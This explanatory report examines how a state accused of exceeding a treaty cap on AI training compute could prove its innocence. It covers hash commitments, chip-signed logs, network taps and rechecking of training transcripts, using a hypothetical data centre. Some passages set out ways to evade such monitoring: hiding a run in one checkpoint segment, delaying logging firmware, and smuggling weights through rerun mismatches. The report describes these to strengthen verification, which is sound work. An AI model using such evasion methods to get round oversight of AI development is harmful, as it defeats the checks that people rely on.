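# How a state accused of prohibited AI training could prove its innocence without revealing secrets

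## What the accused state would have to prove

A limit on AI training is a proposed international rule that would cap how much computing anyone may use to train a single AI model. People who propose such limits mostly worry that more powerful systems could escape human control or help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. They choose to limit computing because it requires physical hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. If states ever adopt such a rule, one of them will probably accuse another of secretly breaking it. Even if the accused state is innocent, it may struggle to prove it, because the records that could clear it are among its most valuable secrets.

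An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by repeatedly running the model on huge amounts of data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly, all on computer chips. Inference is using a finished model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the weights. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash.

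The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training a model of the most common designs takes six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The talks so far

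No verified limit on training appears to be in force anywhere. The nearest thing is a conversation between the United States and China. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. Days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes both in the official list of outcomes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would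 justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

A binding cap on training does not seem close. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders did not want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) considered this about the least two such powers could agree on. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

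In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary ways to check a commitment, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but they caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

### A rule that a state could break

A state can be accused of prohibited training only if a rule defines what is prohibited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty specific enough to serve as that rule. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt to the development of AI far smarter than humans. They concede that there is no political will for their treaty, and their thresholds are best guesses that negotiators could change.

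The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be approved and monitored, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. Post-training, the further training of a model after its main run, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are low enough that two 2025 models would have exceeded the main one. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, chips with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

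Under the treaty's definitions, the accused has to show both how big a training run was and what weights it started from. The official size is the number of operations in the format actually used or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot make a run count as smaller by switching number formats. The starting weights matter because any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. A run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is therefore allowed if it starts from random weights but is a violation if it starts from the weights of a pre-treaty model, even though the chips do the same amount of work.

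### The accusation

Suppose a treaty with these thresholds is in force. State B has declared a data centre called Northgate, which holds 20,000 H100-equivalents. For April to June, B reported one training run there, for the 6 × 10^23 FLOP model described above, and it had obtained approval for that run. B reported the rest of Northgate's work as inference for a public chatbot, some business customers and the defence ministry. It did not describe the defence ministry's share further.

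In September, state A accuses state B of training a second model at Northgate during that quarter, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit.

Northgate is large enough for this to be plausible. At half of peak speed, about 770 H100s running for the whole quarter would be enough, which is less than 4% of the chips in the building. At the same speed, all 20,000 could do it in three and a half days.

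The technical literature calls B the "prover" and whoever checks its evidence the "verifier", terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security. The verifier could be A or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks states as a third party. B would have good reason to prefer a third party, since A is its competitor as well as its accuser.

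### Three claims B might make

B could try to establish any or all of the following:

1. The declared run was lawful.
2. The known chips at Northgate did no other training that the treaty forbids.
3. B has no hidden chips on which it could have trained the model.

The claims an accused state would have to prove fit a framework that Baker and colleagues built for routine verification. The framework separates declared uses of large-scale computing from undeclared ones. For declared uses, the verifier has to check that the declaration is accurate and that the declared activity obeys the rules, because a state might lie about a run or honestly report one that breaks the treaty. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to check that known data centres did no unreported work and that no unreported clusters of chips exist. If all these checks pass, it follows that the state did not break the rules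 on a large scale. In practice the verifier will be less than certain at each step, and Baker and colleagues suggest that it might settle for something like 90% confidence.

The claim about the declared run is the easiest to prove because it concerns a single past event. B has the code, the data and the checkpoints. The verifier has to check whether this code and data produced these weights, and whether the run started from random numbers. That may be technically hard, but the task is limited. Proving this claim would do little to rebut the accusation, however, because A could accept B's whole account of the declared run and still believe what it alleges about the other 770 chips.

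To show that Northgate did no other forbidden training, B has to account for everything that 20,000 chips did over 91 days. This is a finite amount of work, so B can in principle cover all of it, but small gaps matter. At half of peak speed, Northgate could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter. The treaty limit is only 1.3% of that, so B could account for 98% of the work and still leave room for a forbidden run. Compute accounting, the method for adding up the work, can therefore rule out such a run only if its margin of error is smaller than the treaty limit.

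Baker and colleagues designed their framework for "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even a modest reading of that, such as 2,000 H100s running for two months at half speed, comes to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues and more than A accuses B of using. Baker and colleagues also warn that methods relying on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A low limit may be prudent because so little is known about where the danger starts, but it makes innocence harder to demonstrate. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

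To support its claim that it has no hidden chips, the accused state can hand over a list of its data centres, but no document can show that the list is complete. The evidence has to come from searches that find nothing, and each search only lowers the probability that hidden chips exist.

The accusation's wording helps B somewhat, because A named a specific building and quarter. If B can account for the known chips at Northgate and let someone check the building for extra ones, the accusation as stated fails. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters inside known data centres separately from standalone hidden sites, and a single building is far easier to search than a country. But A can then say that it named the wrong building. How much B has to prove therefore depends partly on whether the rules let A change its allegation, which is a question about the burden of proof.

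B also cannot treat the claims as fully separate. Suppose B did 6 × 10^23 FLOP of unreported training at Northgate and another 6 × 10^23 at a hidden site, all on the same model. Each part is below the limit, but the total is above it. Baker and colleagues note this problem and suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold used in each check. This solves the problem for the verifier, but an innocent state would have to account for its chips twice as precisely.

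They also argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. This makes it harder for an honest B to clear itself, because if A thinks a guilty B would have used a hidden site, even perfect evidence about the declared run should hardly change A's mind.

### Why it matters when B fixed the record

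Suppose B responds in September with a complete set of logs and checkpoints for Northgate. A can reply that B has had time to fabricate them. B's case would be much stronger if it could show that the same files already existed at the start of July.

It can do this with a hash, without having shown the files to anyone. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code 256 bits long, or 64 characters when written out. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to reconstruct an unknown file from its code.

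On 1 July, B computes the hash of its Northgate records and deposits the code with the verifier, who notes the date, while B keeps the records. If a dispute arises, B shows the records, or the relevant part of them, to an inspector or machine that both sides trust to compute the hash again. If the codes match, these are the July records. Cryptographers call the deposited code a commitment because it binds B to the content of the records before the verifier has learned it.

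A plain hash can give away content that is easy to guess. Say B commits to the number of chips that the defence ministry used, which must lie between 0 and 20,000. A could hash all 20,001 possible answers and see which one matches. B can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the file before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it opens the commitment. B might also deposit commitments to fifty different accounts of the quarter and later open whichever suits it best, so the rules should allow only one commitment per data centre per period. If B wants to reveal one checkpoint without the others, it can hash the files separately and combine the hashes in a tree, which lets the verifier check a single file against the one deposited hash.

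A matching, consistent record is stronger evidence of innocence the more likely an innocent B is to produce it compared with a guilty B. An early commitment helps by making it harder for a guilty B to produce one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that A starts out thinking guilt and innocence are equally likely, and that an innocent B produces a good record 95% of the time (sometimes files get lost). If a guilty B can write its records after hearing the accusation and succeeds 80% of the time, a good record should raise A's probability of innocence from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If B had to commit to its records in July, and a guilty B would then succeed only 10% of the time, the probability should rise to about 90%.

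A guilty B could still commit to false records in July, but forgery would be much harder then because B wouldn't yet know which weeks A would ask about or what other evidence A had collected, such as readings of the building's power use. Records written in September can be made to fit all of that. The advantage of early commitment depends on how much independent evidence could contradict the records. If there is none, forging them in July is about as safe as forging them in September.

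A commitment also covers only what B put into it. The hash of the declared run's files is useful evidence about that run, but not about whether there was a second one. Commitments to the logs of every chip at Northgate would help B show that the known chips did nothing else. They would be almost no help in ruling out hidden chips, since a state with a secret data centre would leave out its logs.

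### What B stands to lose

B could in principle answer much of the accusation by opening everything at Northgate to A's experts. The table lists the main reasons even an innocent B would refuse.

| Secret | Who would gain from it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Rival states and companies, which could run the model without paying to train it; criminals, who could remove its safeguards |
| Training data | Rival developers, which would save the cost of collecting and cleaning it |
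| Algorithms and training code | Rival developers, which could build better models with the same computing |
| Users' data | Foreign intelligence services, blackmailers, and competitors of B's business customers |
| Military workloads | The armed forces of A and of any other adversary, which would learn what B is working on |

Weights are the easiest of these to lose all at once. At two bytes per weight, B's declared model is 20 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Anyone who copies it has the full product of the training run, and B cannot make it secret again.

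Algorithms might matter even more under a treaty than they do without one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If everyone faces the same cap, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can do what others would need three times the permitted computing to do. An inspector who reads B's training code could pass on that advantage, and A is the state best placed to use it. (The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would shrink such leads over time but would not remove those that already exist.)

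Baker and colleagues consider the location and ownership of data centres less sensitive than records of what the chips did. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though an adversary could use such a list to choose military targets, as it could with a list of data centres. This makes the problem of hidden chips somewhat easier, because B can declare its sites at a tolerable risk. But proving that the list is complete may mean letting inspectors into places that have nothing to do with AI.

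B would probably have to reveal the most to support the claim that Northgate's chips did nothing else. For the declared run, B has to expose one model, its data and its code, and it can keep anything especially sensitive out of that run in advance. To account for the whole building, it has to explain the chatbot's traffic, its customers' work and the defence ministry's share. It cannot leave out the military chips, because if the ministry had 5% of Northgate, that would be enough to train the model A describes.

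## Logs signed by the hardware

A log that Northgate's chips kept and B could not edit would be stronger evidence than records B wrote itself. Many AI chips already have some of the security features this would need, though their makers added them for other reasons.

### How a chip could keep the record

The process starts with secure boot. When a chip switches on, it loads firmware, the low-level software that controls how it operates. A chip with secure boot checks the firmware's digital signature and runs the firmware only if an approved party, normally the manufacturer, has signed it. If every signed version keeps a log, the chip cannot work without keeping one.

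The chip also holds a private key, a secret number stored where the owner should not be able to read it. It signs messages with this key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

An attestation is a signed message that identifies the chip and the software it is running. The arbiter sends a random number with each request and the chip includes it in the reply, so B cannot reuse an old reply. Nvidia already offers attestation commercially in a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Each chip signs measurements of its software, and Nvidia's servers compare them with reference values and return a pass or a fail. The service does not support attestation on Northgate's H100s, only on newer generations of chips.

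Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to reading attestation results, lists items such as the driver version and whether the measurements match the reference values. Items like these do not describe the work the chip did, so a chip running approved firmware could pass attestation every day while training a prohibited model.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed firmware that would record traces of the work as well. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the size of B's declared run.) The scheme relies on the fact that large models do not fit in one chip's memory. Developers split the weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip, so during training every chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model. Logging would work like this:

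1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip.
2. The chip copies its shard to storage that B controls.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard.
4. The firmware either saves the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or has the chip sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip cannot resume until the server confirms receipt.

The timing has to be random, or B could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. Snapshots also slow training, since the other chips in the run may have to wait for the frozen one. Shavit's worked examples assume that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average.

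### What an arbiter could read from the log

At that rate, Northgate's chips would log about 182,000 hashes in the quarter, which would take up only about 6 megabytes. B could hand over the whole list, then produce the shard behind each hash and say which workload it came from. For training, Shavit would also require a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints that led to the hashed weights. Neutral experts could check the transcript by rerunning parts of the training.

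The secret run A alleges would have left about 7,000 hashes, whether B used 770 chips all quarter or the whole building for three and a half days. About 4,700 would date from after the run passed the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Earlier hashes would not prove a violation, because B could have stopped at the limit. If B were guilty, it would need false but lawful-looking explanations for thousands of snapshots. Shavit thinks it would plausibly be very difficult to find a second legitimate transcript that leads to exactly the logged weights, but treats this as an open technical problem.

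B might instead tamper with the chips so that they log nothing. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. Inspectors would therefore take a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering. If B had used 770 chips all quarter, a sample of about 60 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. B could keep foreign inspectors out of Northgate by sending the sampled chips, with the storage removed, to a neutral site.

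Inspectors have to sample more chips as the stock grows. Shavit calculates that they would have to examine roughly 3,000 chips a year from a stock of 100,000 to be 90% sure of catching every run of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP within a month.

A could learn something even from unexplained hashes. Inference does not change the weights, so a chip that serves the same chatbot for weeks should keep producing the same hash, while a chip in a training run should produce a new one each time. This pattern would help an innocent B, but A could also use it to estimate how many of Northgate's chips were training. If the defence ministry was running a published model, A might even identify it by hashing pieces of that model and looking for a match. Adding a random number to each shard before hashing would prevent both, but it would also hide the pattern that helps B.

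To explain the hashes, B has to show someone the shards, which are pieces of its models. Confidential computing is meant to avoid this. B and the verifier would agree on a program that takes in B's encrypted shards, recomputes the hashes and outputs only "match" or "no match". The hardware would keep the data hidden from everyone but B and sign the result to show that this program produced it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined. But attackers with physical access have broken commercial confidential computing, so an arbiter should not rely on it alone.

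### What the log would leave out

The log covers only registered chips, so it cannot help rule out hidden ones. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, but hundreds of thousands had already been sold by 2023. Many of those lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them.

Shavit would also exempt a fraction of registered chips from logging until firmware has a straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as climate modelling. He knows of no such method yet. With these exemptions, the guarantee applies only to the chips that B agrees to have monitored. This is a serious gap at Northgate, where B would probably most like to exempt the defence ministry's chips.

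The log also doesn't record what a model is for. If B opens the records behind a hash, an arbiter can learn which data and code produced the weights. But the same model might help doctors or weapons designers, and its training could look identical either way. This is a serious problem for a rule that bans military uses, though it matters little for one based on the number of operations.

Finally, the log is useful only for periods when the chips were recording. Shavit warns that an owner could delay installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection, so the chips should attest to their firmware earlier.

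### Who made the chip

An arbiter who relies on these logs also relies on whoever designed and made the chip. In Nvidia's service, for instance, Nvidia issues the certificates used to verify the signatures, supplies the reference values, and runs the servers that do the comparison.

If B's companies made Northgate's chips, A could suspect them of building in a way to switch the logging off. If A's companies made the chips, A would worry less about that, but B would have to run monitoring firmware from a company that answers to a rival government. Baker and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer might be able to transfer the power to approve firmware to a verifier. That would help with the firmware, but any flaw built into the silicon would remain.

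China and Nvidia had a dispute of this kind in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control the chips). China Daily's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and "submit relevant proof materials". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia still stood to lose sales of hundreds of thousands of chips.

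The regulator's public case was weak. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who believed Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. It also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for mandatory tracking features in exported chips. A bill introduced that May would have required "security mechanisms" in high-end chips to detect smuggling, but it had not moved forward. These proposals showed that some Americans wanted such features, but they were little evidence that the H20 had them.

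Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. It then argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a backdoor would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The post also cited the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws. These arguments suggest that Nvidia would be unwise to build a backdoor, but they don't give a Chinese engineer any way to check whether the H20 has one.

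It is hard to see what Nvidia could have given the regulator, even in private, that would have settled the matter. It could have offered its design files and some chips to take apart, but that would have exposed trade secrets and still left room for doubt. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon. They added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope could barely detect the change. The paper also quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

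China then required a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged its AI companies to buy domestic chips in the meantime, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. China does not appear to have published a result. In December 2025 Nvidia repeated its denial while announcing a monitoring program whose code customers can read, which lets them check the program but not the chip it runs on. Better evidence might not have changed China's position, because doubts about Nvidia helped Chinese suppliers and so gave China a commercial reason to leave the question unresolved.

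### Logs taken from the cables

A verifier can avoid relying on the AI chip by collecting the log outside it, with a network tap. This device copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, either between chips or between the data centre and the outside world. It does far less than an AI chip, so experts have less to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states agree on one simple, public design. B could oversee the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart to confirm that they contain nothing extra. The verifier could do similar checks and put the taps in enclosures that would show signs of any tampering.

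Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that rivals can jointly trust any complex chip. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes that each side use its own trusted devices and that the two sides compare the outputs. Both sides would then need to inspect only a few optical parts, such as splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two identical copies. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, with no logic that could hide a backdoor.

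*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) applies this approach to all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Their design is for a "Secure Gateway Device" that sits just inside the data centre, where B's systems have already decrypted incoming traffic. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry hidden messages, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing. It hashes the contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives B the same stream, so B can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building. Each side records the arrival times itself.

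The device logs only hashes because the traffic includes customers' questions, the chatbot's answers and whatever the defence ministry sends. If the verifier received the contents, B would have to trust it not to read them. B keeps the contents instead. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and challenge B to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the verifier. If B had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

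Because very short messages are easy to guess from their hashes, Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing many packets together.

One storage estimate is for a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The cluster sends each token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, so its outgoing traffic is 40 gigabytes per second. With a separate hash for every token, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and B would store 1,260 petabytes of contents. Hard drives for the contents would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, and grouping tokens could cut it by several orders of magnitude. On the same assumptions, Northgate's quarter would need about 10 petabytes of hashes and 63 of contents.

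With this device in place, B could still train a forbidden model inside Northgate, but would find it harder to get the model out unnoticed. To show that no such training happened, B would also need either to have enough of the traffic recomputed to establish that its chips had no spare time, or to install taps between the chips. Those taps would be more expensive because the chips exchange far more data with each other.

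B might also be able to get the model out without much difficulty. When a verifier reruns a chatbot's answers, small hardware differences can change some of the words, so the verifier has to tolerate slight mismatches, and B could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At Northgate's size, it would be about 4 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 200-gigabyte model in under five days. This is a worst case, in which B controls every answer, and software that gives exactly repeatable answers could shrink the leak a great deal. Guards would also have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk or sent it by a hidden radio link.

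An innocent B could appear to have violated the treaty because of an ordinary fault. If the verifier challenges a hash and B has lost the data behind it, for example in a hard drive failure, Cankaya's protocol treats B as having failed outright. When a recomputed answer does not match, the cause might be cheating, a software bug or a memory error. Cankaya says that the two sides need to measure ordinary error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but he does not specify the procedure.

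### What has been tested

Nobody appears to have built the Secure Gateway Device yet. Its designers say that similar components already work in stock exchanges and military networks, but that the whole system still needs testing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

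The startup Lucid Computing is preparing a more adversarial test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute that runs its own clusters. The first version adds monitoring to two servers with eight H100s each, and is meant to verify where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. A separate board in each server starts before the server itself, checks the server's firmware and signs its power readings. Other equipment observes network traffic without keeping the contents, and another device compares all these signals with the signed job declaration. The signals include the chips' own attestations, but the design does not depend on them alone.

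The institute will then attack the system. It writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. These conditions matter because Lucid sells verification technology and would benefit from a good result. The planned attacks include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. To pass, the system must detect unauthorised moves of the chips and network traffic above an agreed limit, and estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. At Northgate, an error of that size would leave room for several forbidden runs.

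Lucid has not reported any findings, so an arbiter cannot yet learn from the testbed whether such logs survive a determined attack. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty and cannot verify undeclared chips, and that scaling it up is an unsolved problem. Northgate has 1,250 times as many chips as the testbed.

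## Training records rechecked by neutral experts

B needs the training transcript to explain the hashes in a chip's signed log. For the declared run at Northgate, the transcript would contain the code and settings, the random seed (a short number from which the software derives all its random choices), the 10 trillion tokens in the order the model read them, and the checkpoints.

### How the check would work

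Shavit took the basic procedure for checking a transcript from research on a commercial problem, how a developer can prove that a model is its own work. At Northgate it would go roughly like this:

1. B loads the transcript onto computers that both sides trust. The checker hashes the files and compares the hashes with the ones B deposited earlier.
2. The checker uses the seed to generate the starting weights again. If they match the first checkpoint, the run started from random numbers and not from an older model.
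3. The checker picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each segment, the checker loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the data recorded for that segment, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
5. If everything matches, the checker works out the size of the run from the number of weights and tokens.

The checker has to tolerate small differences between the recorded and recomputed checkpoints, because chips may round the same calculation differently each time. One measure is the distance between the two sets of weights, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. The two sides would agree beforehand on how large this ratio may be.

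Repeating the whole run would take another 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the rounding differences would build up until the final weights no longer matched. Restarting from each recorded checkpoint keeps those differences small.

### How many segments to rerun

Suppose 1% of the segments are false, and that rerunning a false one always exposes it. Each random pick then has a 99% chance of missing, so n picks all miss with probability 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05:

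n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The checker therefore has to rerun 299 segments, however long the run is, provided it has many more segments than that. If a rerun exposes a false segment only half the time, the number doubles to 598.

If B saved 10,000 checkpoints, one for every billion tokens, 299 segments would be about 3% of the run. At half of peak speed, 100 H100s could rerun them in a little over four days.

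For the declared run to have exceeded the treaty limit, B must have left out at least 4 × 10^23 FLOP, equal to two-thirds of what it reported. If it had spread the extra training evenly, every segment would be false and a single rerun could expose it. A careful cheater would instead hide all of it in one segment, between two checkpoints, and a random sample of 299 of the 10,000 segments would have only a 3% chance of including that one. The checker should therefore also scan every segment for warning signs that take little compute to detect, such as an unusually large change in the weights, and rerun any segments that look odd.

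An innocent B has to worry about false alarms. If an honest segment fails the comparison once in a thousand times, 299 reruns have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. The rules should therefore require a second rerun before anyone treats a failure as a violation.

### Making a transcript hard to forge

Forged records passed some of the early schemes of this kind. Shavit responded by defining what a satisfactory scheme, which he calls a proof of training transcript, would have to achieve. It has two parts: rules for how B trains and reports (R), and a procedure for checking the report (V). They have to meet three conditions:

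- V accepts a true transcript with probability greater than 1 − δ1, where δ1 is small.
- V takes no more than a set time J. Shavit calls this being "J-efficient".
- Nobody can produce, in less than a set time F, a forged transcript that V accepts with probability greater than 1 − δ2. This is being "F-hard".

A transcript counts as forged if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than an agreed amount. The minimum time a forgery must take, F, may have to be longer than the original training took, since a state might be willing to pay for a run twice if that let it cheat unnoticed. Shavit did not provide a scheme that provably meets the definition.

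He did suggest some rules that would help. B could commit to its data and settings before the run starts, when it can't yet know the resulting weights. The rules could also require every run to start from weights generated by a public method from a short seed. Otherwise B could report a single run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP as four lawful runs of 7.5 × 10^23, by presenting the final weights of each as fresh starting weights for the next. And the checker could keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that B has to commit to a transcript without knowing every test it must pass.

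*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned some of these ideas into working tests. A hash of the training data determines the seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item in the dataset therefore changes both, which makes it very hard to tailor false data to a model that already exists.

The other main test relies on the fact that just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen. This advantage then fades. A checker can therefore take a small sample of the data recorded for each segment and see whether the model's predictions of it improve at the right checkpoint. This needs no retraining, so the checker can do it for every segment.

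Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. Using 1% of the data, the prediction test exposed checkpoints that did not come from real training and gave a good estimate of how much of the declared data the developer had skipped. It could not detect extra, undeclared data, because the checker had no samples of that data to test. Rerunning the segment detected additions as small as 5%. The researchers estimated that the new tests require 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any reruns.

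This was encouraging, but the GPT-2 run was tiny. It took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and B's declared run is about 90,000 times larger. Choi and colleagues found that the effect on predictions grew stronger in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. They also assumed that the checker could see all the data, code and weights and would keep them secret, but B could hardly trust anyone A had approved to keep its secrets.

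### How exact a rerun can be

The tolerance in these comparisons leaves some room for cheating, and an honest state could still fail. Both problems would disappear if a rerun could reproduce the original bit for bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) showed that this is now often possible for inference.

The differences come from rounding. A chip rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can give a slightly different answer from a + (b + c), and a chip adding thousands of numbers in parallel may group them in many ways. Cankaya ran models repeatedly on unmodified software and found that the resulting variation was mostly not random, though developers often treat it as if it were. The results were identical when the type of chip, software, number format, division of the model between chips and number of requests in the batch were the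 same, even on separate A100 chips rented from two cloud companies. The exceptions were a few models whose software let parts of a sum arrive in an unpredictable order.

To make exact checks possible, B would have to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model between chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number each time. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. On one part of a model with 4 billion weights, its results matched all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared. A checker could therefore test B's records without buying B's chips or trusting their maker. Rerunning 3,200 typical exchanges a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone,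 and at least ten times as many with the program's overhead.

These results matter at Northgate because B reported most of the building's work as inference. If B had added unreported requests to a batch, the batch size would change and the rounding might change too. But Cankaya found that with long texts, different batch sizes often gave identical results, and some newer software is designed to make batch size irrelevant. He suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding reveals the batch size. Even then, a perfect match would show only that a chip did the recorded work, and B could have used the same chip for something else between recorded jobs.

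Cankaya did not test training. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each weight, and common programs for this add numbers in an unpredictable order. Other programs always use the same order, and some leading developers already prefer them because they make faults easier to trace. A treaty could require such programs for any run that needs approval. But until someone shows that a large training run can be repeated exactly, a checker will need to allow for small differences between the original results and the rerun.

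Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, allow reruns to differ within a tolerance and focus on reducing the computation they require. Their system, published in March, is for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further on the customer's data) but isn't allowed to see the weights. The company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and sends the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. Later the customer picks blocks at random. A secure enclave, the protected part of a processor that confidential computing relies on, reruns those blocks and reports only whether the results match.

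Each block is small enough for an enclave on an ordinary processor, even when the whole model is not. On language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the record-keeping made fine-tuning 11–36% slower, and checking a block took between 20 seconds and about two minutes. The records took up 130–300 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, which may be acceptable for fine-tuning but not for a run on 10 trillion tokens. Jin and colleagues also found that the tolerance can matter a great deal. When they checked inference in a common 16-bit format, the rounding errors were large enough to hide tampering, while a 32-bit format made them at least a thousand times smaller. They assume that nobody breaks into the enclave.

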